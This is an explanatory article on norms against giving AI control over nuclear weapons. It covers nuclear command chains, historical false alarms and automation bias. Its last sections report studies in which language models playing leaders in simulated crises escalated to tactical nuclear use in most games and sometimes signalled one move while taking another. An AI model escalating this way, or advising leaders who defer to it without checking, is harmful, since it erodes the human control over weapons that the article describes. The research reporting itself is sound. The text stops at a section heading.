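# Norms against linking AI to nuclear and other weapons

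## How weapons are commanded and where AI can enter

The norm against linking AI to weapons is the expectation that people, not AI systems, control the use of weapons, above all nuclear weapons. It reflects the worry that armed forces will build AI into so much of their work that the people responsible for a nuclear strike lose effective control over the decision, perhaps without noticing. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, links that loss of control to a higher risk of miscalculation. Seven nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan) have endorsed human control in some form but have not agreed which uses of AI it rules out.

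How a nuclear order comes about determines what the norm would have to cover. As Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a leader decides, and a human chain of command carries the decision to the crews who launch. No known arrangement gives the leader a launch button like the one in films. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces.

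The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that many conventional networks and sensors also feed into the nuclear ones. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces afterwards. A leader would have weeks for this in some crises, but only minutes if enemy missiles seem to be in flight and the plan is to launch before they land.

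### From the first signal to the weapon

The chain begins with satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that this step is semi-automated in the United States, where computers detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the data. Machine learning would replace rules written by a programmer with patterns learned from past data. During training, the system adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until they capture these patterns, and it then applies them to new data. Lin stresses that people generally cannot read the resulting rules.

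AI could reduce the number of false tracks. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor starts to malfunction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists faster processing of satellite and radar data as a potentially stabilising use of AI, because it would give decision-makers more time.

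A launch may be an attack, a test or a space launch, and officers have to judge which it is given everything else that is going on. Conventional software helps by calculating where a missile is likely to come down. Machine learning could also merge sources that analysts now read separately. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi doubts that such systems understand the political and military context on which the judgement depends.

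Language models, which produce and summarise text, could enter at the same point by condensing intelligence reports. Shanahan considered them too brittle and opaque for this in 2025, but expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work. He is at least as concerned about how the models' output could reach nuclear planning. An analyst far outside the nuclear enterprise may use a language model for an assessment that later feeds into that planning, possibly without the knowledge of anyone who relies on it.

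The US president then consults the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders. The options they discuss rest on earlier work by US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces and helps to nominate and vet targets. Conventional computers already support that planning, and AI could revise the options during a war. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, imagines such a system in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), a conversation between former US officials. It would show the president which targets no longer matter for the political aim and which ones other weapons have already destroyed. People could hardly keep track of that in real time. The same prospect alarms Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026),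 he warns of leaders with little time receiving a list of countermoves devised by algorithms.

This kind of software is called decision support. It sorts information or proposes options for a person who formally decides. The term covers a wide range of programs, from those that filter radar returns to those that recommend a strike.

The authority to use nuclear weapons rests with different people in different countries, as Saalman (2026) describes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. In India, that power belongs to a Political Council under the prime minister. Chinese official documents give few details, but outside analysts place the authority in the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. The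 Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for automated retaliation, but Lin finds no serious proposal today to entrust the launch decision to a computer, with or without AI.

Once a leader orders a launch, the order must reach the launch crews, and they must be able to tell that it is genuine. The system must ensure both that a weapon works whenever the proper authority orders its use and that it never goes off otherwise. People relay and check the order with the help of codes and protected communication links. In China, the order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the regional joint commands. This would save time and also remove some of the people who might question the order.

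AI can help defend these networks by watching for intruders. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention cybersecurity as an area where US work on AI in NC3 continues. AI agents, which carry out tasks across networks with little or no supervision, are a harder case. An agent with permission to repair or reroute a military network would be very close to the launch order even if nobody had given it a role in launching. Shanahan thinks militaries will very probably adopt agents, and observes that it is easier to direct an advanced system towards a task than to enforce what it must not do.

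The last step is the weapon itself. Crews launch the missile, which then flies without them. That kind of automation is decades old. The US Minuteman III, a land-based missile, steers by inertial navigation, and the submarine-launched Trident II corrects its course by the stars. Neither has any publicly reported learning software. AI could let a weapon recognise a target, evade defences or wait near a target area. Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president approves "option 1A" as a whole, and autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets without a separate approval for each. No US nuclear delivery system has that capability now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates fully autonomous nuclear weapons as highly risky because current technology has trouble identifying objects reliably,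 navigating without satellite positioning and resisting cyberattack.

AI can also raise nuclear risk from outside the chain, where a rule about NC3 would not apply. Lin imagines a system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. AI that finds hidden missile submarines can also raise the risk, because those submarines assure a state that it could still retaliate after a first strike.

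### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of the norm uses the image of a loop. In 2012 the US Defense Department defined a human as "in the loop" when a weapon system must have "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human on the loop watches and can stop a system that chooses and attacks targets without human input. When the human is out of the loop, nobody has either role.

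These definitions fit a gun or a missile battery better than a chain of command, because they concern the moment of engagement, and a nuclear decision has half a dozen steps before that. Lin notes that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch, but that no one has settled whether it also includes assessing early warning or recommending targets. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), states have no shared understanding of "in the loop", "on the loop" or "human control", which hinders the development of norms. The Pentagon left the loop terms out of its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons but still uses them for nuclear weapons.

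An example expanded from one of Lin's illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a state automates every step between its satellites and its leader. Software processes the sensor data, separates missiles from noise, estimates where they are heading, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response with high confidence. The leader considers the recommendation for four minutes and gives the order. A human was in the loop and authorised the strike, but everything the leader knew came from the system whose reliability was in question, so there was nothing to check it against. The leader could have refused, but that would have meant overruling the only available account of events, on instinct, with missiles apparently on the way.

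No promise to keep a human in the loop would have been broken in this scene, but responsible people would largely lack human control in the fuller sense, meaning the ability to understand, decide on, prevent and stop the use of a weapon.

### Three things a norm could forbid

The narrowest norm would forbid AI systems that launch nuclear weapons, or choose to, without a person's decision. It would rule out AI-run automated retaliation and, on a slightly wider reading, nuclear weapons that pick their own targets after launch. This is the easiest version to agree on, because hardly anyone argues for what it forbids. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says states should avoid using AI in automated retaliatory launch. The norm's weakness is that it leaves out other uses of AI. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that preventing a machine takeover of the arsenal does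 little to prevent unintended launches, which could also result from AI elsewhere in the system.

A norm could instead cover AI that advises. Kimball proposes that states not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to pick new ones once a nuclear war has begun, and that they keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. Such a norm would at least partly address the case of the isolated leader. It would also have to distinguish advice from information, which is hard because even a program that discards a radar track as a flock of birds is, in a sense, giving advice.

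The broadest norm would keep AI out of the chain entirely. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who also speaks in ChinaTalk, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve warning and detection, and the danger lies in the decision to use weapons. Staff in nuclear commands write reports on word processors that suggest the next word, which Lin cites as a use of AI in nuclear command that nobody minds. In practice, supporters of a total ban would have to include this software or justify exempting it.

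A government can sincerely support "human control of nuclear weapons" and mean only that AI will not fire them. The serious disagreement is about AI advice, because militaries see the benefit there and because a person can lose control while still formally making the decision.

### How a norm, a resolution and a treaty differ

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A state that ignores a norm based only on political statements damages its reputation and its rivals' trust, but breaks no legal obligation. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who took part in the diplomacy, considers it a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but would not call it an agreement.

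On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to adopt resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly can recommend this to states but cannot compel them, although its resolutions sometimes help lead to a treaty.

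A treaty binds the states that join it and can include inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes arms control agreements as restrictions on developing, testing, producing, deploying or using particular weapons. The paper distinguishes these agreements from confidence-building measures, which lower risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. An example would be a state notifying its rivals that it has changed its warning software. Treaties can expire, as New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian nuclear forces, did in February 2026.

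Political statements and a resolution address AI in nuclear command, but no treaty does. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not holding talks on how to implement the human-in-the-loop principle. Kimball wants binding rules because governments can change national policies at any time.

### What is publicly known about four nuclear powers

Secrecy limits any account of current practice. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any given purpose in nuclear command. In September of that year, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. More information has become public since then, nearly all of it about the United States.

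In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyse vast streams of data. This is the strongest official statement so far. But Correll named no system, and the command's mission extends well beyond warning and launch orders, so his statement does not establish that AI is used for either. Three months later Scharre and Depp described nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. One guess that would reconcile the two accounts is that most of the AI at Strategic Command does ordinary data analysis.

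Other American projects are on record as plans or as support work:

- The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces in one command network includes NC3 among its lines of effort, and Fujimoto and Benz place AI at the heart of the part of that strategy that makes sense of incoming data.
- The Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026) reports is now scattered across 60 disconnected systems.
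- The agency that maintains US warheads has a published strategy for using AI in their design, simulation and upkeep.

Other accounts of AI's role rely on inference. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential for AI in radio receivers, communication terminals and the voice-conference links that serve the president. Saalman also sees indications of AI in the B-52H bomber's maintenance and decision-making. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) concludes from scattered contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering systems that predict enemy launches and help to stop missiles before they leave the ground. This is the magazine's interpretation, and it is less certain than Correll's testimony.

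China's government says it is building up strategic early warning and command and control, but it discloses little about their structure and does not say what part AI plays. Chinese press reports and procurement records give some details. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on using machine learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. An air force academy has reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight. Neither project is evidence of AI in nuclear command itself. On the weapons, Saalman says only that AI pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 missile strike moving ships and that the H-6N bomber "may" have automated decision aids.

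India's documented uses of AI are mostly in production and reconnaissance. The director of a state missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it uses AI to streamline manufacturing, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. India's Rafale jets, which analysts count among its nuclear forces, carry French equipment that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Almost nothing is documented about AI in India's nuclear command. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the UN declined to discuss the subject with Saalman.

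Russia has disclosed the least of the four. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says the Russian, US and Chinese militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command, but it cites no Russian programme. The Russian system that most worries US officials is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which McGuire associates with a risk of accidental use. Such a drone needs much autonomy to reach its target, but whether any of that autonomy depends on machine learning is not public.

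## False alarms, short decision times and trust in machine output

Governments say little about how AI performs in nuclear command, but there are detailed records of older warning computers that falsely reported attacks. These records are relevant to the most immediate way people could lose control of a nuclear decision, in which a machine errs and the people who receive its output have neither the time nor the grounds to overrule it.

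### How many minutes a leader has

Hart and Goldwater, who investigated false alarms for the Senate, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a Soviet intercontinental missile would have needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that a missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. Detection uses up part of that time. Satellites detect the heat of the engines shortly after launch. Radars pick up submarine missiles within minutes and intercontinental ones several minutes later. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older northern radars about 15. A 1960s radar system gave three to seven minutes of warning for launches from submarines off the North American coast.

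Officers then have to assess the warning and reach the president, and the launch order has to get to the crews in time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The estimate comes second-hand from the memoirs of his former colleague Robert Gates and describes the United States in about 1980. It applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy missiles land, which not every nuclear state has planned to do.

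### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile strike. So did screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed a simulated attack to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

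Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House cover note. NORAD's staff could not tell at first glance that the attack was spurious. Within a minute, officers at the other two centres noticed that the apparent attack did not match the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the screen. Senior officers conferred and dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him on board.

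Lin argues that an AI system integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report. But that depends on where the test data enter the system. In 1979 the satellites and radars reported nothing, so an AI system connected directly to them would have received the same contradictory evidence as the officers. Lin's warning applies to a design in which test data can replace the sensor data, or in which one system merges everything and people see only its conclusion.

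### June 1980: the random twos

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within about two minutes the duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but at 2.31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards it listed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already hit.

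Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the incident lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference at 2.39 and raised it to a higher level ten minutes later, which triggered further procedures. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

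The timing suggests that the famous telephone calls to Brzezinski came on the same night. According to Gates, Brzezinski's military assistant rang at three in the morning to report some 250 missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since the 1979 alarm came in the daytime.

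The cause was a faulty chip that cost about 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to others. Engineers installed a software fix, but it did not stop the same error on 6 June, when NORAD was running the equipment in its old configuration to find the fault. The bomber crews started their engines again. Brown wrote to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

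The senators concluded that the country had not been at all close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and only people could order a response. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is less reassuring. The operators gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The alerting of bomber crews is weak evidence of this, since standing instructions told the duty officer to alert them at any indication of an attack, to give the aircraft time to escape. The Pentagon's second conference is better evidence because, by one official timeline, it began nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. The senators describe the conference as a way to end the incident and inform everyone, but Podvig finds that explanation far too generous.

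### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of watching the Soviet early-warning satellites. He described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the warning changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction.

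Petrov had several grounds for doubt. Operators who monitored the satellites' visual picture could not confirm a launch. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known to give false alarms. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that was possible. He reported a malfunction, although thirty years later he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. After 23 minutes he knew that nothing had hit.

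The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds when the sun, a satellite and the US missile fields lined up. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the glint could also have registered as hundreds of launches, in which case the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles. Petrov's best argument, that a real attack would involve many missiles, would then have supported treating the alarm as real. Nor is a small number of launches a safe sign of a false alarm. In 1995 a single Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar crews like an American missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

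It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. Podvig (2025) concludes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically and that officers there would probably have recognised it as false without him. Soviet procedure also did not rely on launching on warning. The leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This account rests mostly on memoirs and interviews, because hardly any documents are available. If it is right, Petrov was one of several safeguards, and the most important was a plan that gave the leadership time to wait before ordering a launch.

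### What an alarm is worth

Early-warning satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also detect many harmless events. The United States held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to assess possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack.

Because attacks are so rare, even a very good system will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not estimate any real system. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 10 million. The warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a convincing false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. The chance that an alarm means a real attack is then:

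(0.999 × 1/10,000,000) ÷ (0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 1%

Over a billion days, there would be about 100 attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If AI cut the number of false alarms tenfold, to 1,000, about 9% of alarms would be real.

Operators check the machine's alarms before the leader sees them, which changes the result. In a hypothetical case, operators used to catch 90% of false alarms and never dismissed a real one.

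| Arrangement | False alarms from the machine, per billion days | Share that operators catch | False alarms that reach the leader | Chance that an alarm reaching the leader is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, watchful operators | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 9% |
| AI system, equally watchful operators | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 50% |
| AI system, operators who catch nothing | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 9% |

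A new machine might produce a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but operators might trust it so much that they stop catching its errors. If they used to catch 90% of false alarms, the leader would receive as many as before. If they used to catch 99%, the leader would receive ten times as many.

It is uncertain what share of machine errors real operators catch, but one Soviet malfunction gives a hint. In the mid-1970s, about 30 command centres of the missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, operators at all but one recognised it as an error.

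The result depends even more on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from the original system would be real about 99% of the time. People have to judge that chance from the political situation, as Petrov did, because sensors cannot measure it. A leader who overestimates an enemy's readiness to attack will be almost certain that a false alarm is real.

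### Why operators might stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

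An older laboratory study is closer to the work of a warning crew. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments that were always right.

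These experiments make a drop in vigilance plausible but don't show how large it would be in a nuclear command post. The participants were not warning officers, and experiments have to include errors far more often than a good warning system would make them. Friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defence system are a closer military parallel, but they belong in the discussion of conventional weapons.

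Soviet operators knew that their warning system was unreliable and treated its alarms with suspicion, which Podvig counts among the reasons false alarms did not escalate. Operators would have less reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right. But Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

AI could also make errors harder to recognise. In June 1980, the random twos produced absurd displays, and a call to NORAD could establish what its sensors had detected. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment from a sophisticated AI system and NORAD did not know how the system had reached it. The assessment could be coherent, and every command post could receive the same one. That would remove two of the three grounds for doubt that officers had in 1980. The third, that the sensors had detected nothing, would help only if officers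 could still see the sensor data themselves.

Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that when a system communicates in fluent language, users mistake the fluency for reasoning and a concern for truth, and defer to its output even more than they otherwise would. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress to worsen automation bias in a crisis.

### Almost no attacks to learn from

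No country has ever suffered an attack with nuclear missiles, so there are no recordings of one that engineers could use to train a warning system to distinguish an attack from other launches. They do have plenty of data for the narrower task of identifying a missile. Satellites have recorded tests and space launches for decades, and US satellites detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the Gulf War.

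On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One of them appeared to threaten an unusual area, and senior US officers held a conference to assess it. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, so better recognition of missiles would not have shown the officers that there was no attack.

There have been too few crises to provide much training data. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that this shortage pushes developers towards language models, whose advice in simulated crises raises other problems. Developers can also simulate attacks, as NORAD did for its tests. A model trained on simulations would learn what their designers expect an attack to look like, but a real enemy might attack differently. An opponent might also deliberately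 corrupt the training data.

Confirming a low false alarm rate by testing is just as difficult. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, and conditions stay the same, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n* per day. Confirming the improved rate in the example, 1 false alarm in a million days, would therefore take three million days without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. Engineers can shorten this by replaying old sensor data or running many simulations, but only for conditions that somebody has recorded or imagined. The alignment of sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983 may have been the first of its kind since the system entered service.

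### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning can cite the same incidents, because better technology often ended the alarms. In three of the four cases that Forden reviews, satellites helped settle the matter by showing no massive attack. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites to see the US missile fields from a second angle, free of sun glint. AI could continue this progress. There are plenty of examples of reflected sunlight and rocket exhaust, so a model trained on years of satellite images might learn to tell them apart.

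Agahi thinks software that detects faulty equipment would be especially useful because technical failures caused several past false alarms. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data would have found the error of June 1980 at once. NORAD later added such a check using conventional software, so catching that error did not require AI. But engineers tend to guard against failures that have already happened. The US government's audit office, the GAO, testified in 1985 that false events had continued after the repairs (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Software that learns what normal operation looks like might catch faults that nobody anticipated.

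Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If AI could answer a question in two minutes that takes staff eight, the president would gain six minutes, which might double the time for a decision. Human judgement is not a reliable benchmark for AI. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command took 13 minutes to end its alert after the others had closed their conference. Petrov, who had a civilian education, believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the attack as real.

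This is a strong case for using software to find faults and filter out harmless signals, but a weaker one for using it to tell a leader whether an attack is under way. Lin considers a use of AI less risky when the stakes are small, people have time to review the output, its quality is easy to measure and a failure can be isolated. Fault detection can meet most of these conditions, but deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way meets almost none.

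Combining sensors helps only while their errors stay independent. Suppose, again for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would give one on the same day only once in a million days. If one AI model processes both sets of data and misreads them on 1 day in 100,000, that shared error alone would occur ten times as often as the coincidence. People therefore need a way to see the sensor data without going through the model. The US military drew a similar lesson in 1980, when it told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct feeds before the bombers were alerted.

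Faster analysis does not guarantee more time to think, since a military could use the minutes it saves to launch sooner. Shanahan acknowledges that AI may improve early warning but expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the likely benefits. How a state plans to use its weapons matters as much as the software. A state that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate can treat an AI warning as a reason to get ready and wait for proof, while one that relies on silo-based missiles it must launch before they are destroyed has to decide on the warning alone. Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a missile launch since 2020, although Podvig thinks its forces may still operate much as the Soviet ones did.

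## What AI advisers recommend in simulated nuclear crises

A leader with an accurate warning and plenty of time can still lose control of a nuclear decision if the advice comes from a language model whose tendencies nobody has established. This can happen without any malfunction. Staff ask the model which options make sense and pass its answer up the chain of command, where a person approves it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people with too much information to absorb might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect put the model in charge. They cite a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in July 2023.

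Researchers can't determine a model's leanings from its internal numbers, so they put models into invented crises and count their choices. Rivera and colleagues started this line of research by simulating eight countries over 14 days, with the same model playing every country. They tested five models, and all of them escalated, often abruptly. In rare cases, the models used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in the same simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, which offered no nuclear options. The models and experts chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about equally often, depending on the model. The models were in some respects more willing than the experts to use a new AI weapon, but they also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that the officials it was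 simulating were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its choices.

### Twenty-one games between three models

In the best-known nuclear study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

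In each turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would do (the action), which could differ from the signal. Neither player saw the other's choice before committing to its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

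Payne also included accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the player whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, against military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In the only game without a nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

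All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game where each side had been told the other was about to strike first. The other two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Some of those scenarios told the players that their state's survival was at stake. But GPT-5.2 also launched nuclear strikes in a race for mineral deposits, where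 the side ahead on turn 15 would take everything. Its stated reasoning was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Testing the model only in open-ended crises would have made it look cautious, but a real nuclear crisis may come with a deadline of minutes.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, the smallest being a symbolic gesture, and no player chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest move any player made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

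Claude showed signs of caution in a first-strike scenario. It noted that its intelligence came with only moderate confidence and "significant gaps", and reasoned that acting on a mistaken report could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened with the mildest move just described, but later escalated and won.

### What the rules of the game contributed

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. A player who made a concession would normally have lost territory, so the complete absence of concessions is less surprising. Another rule encouraged nuclear use, because a threat to destroy cities counted as much weaker until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon.

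The briefings also pushed players towards nuclear use. Players in the first-strike scenario read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Those in the regime-survival scenario read that the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered". The 95% therefore partly measures how well the models played a game that favoured nuclear use.

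The accident rule has also drawn criticism. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make an action more severe, that there were 46 of them in 21 games, and that Payne's totals include them. An accident could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, for example. The post also counts by action instead of by game, and finds that tactical strikes or worse made up at most 11% of even the most aggressive model's actions.

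These two ways of counting fit together. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore 32 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the share of games with at least one strike would be:

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

The models did not recommend using nuclear weapons at every opportunity, contrary to what some headlines implied. But the 11% figure is still not very reassuring, because a crisis involves many decisions and a single strike is enough to start a nuclear war.

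### The same question, five times

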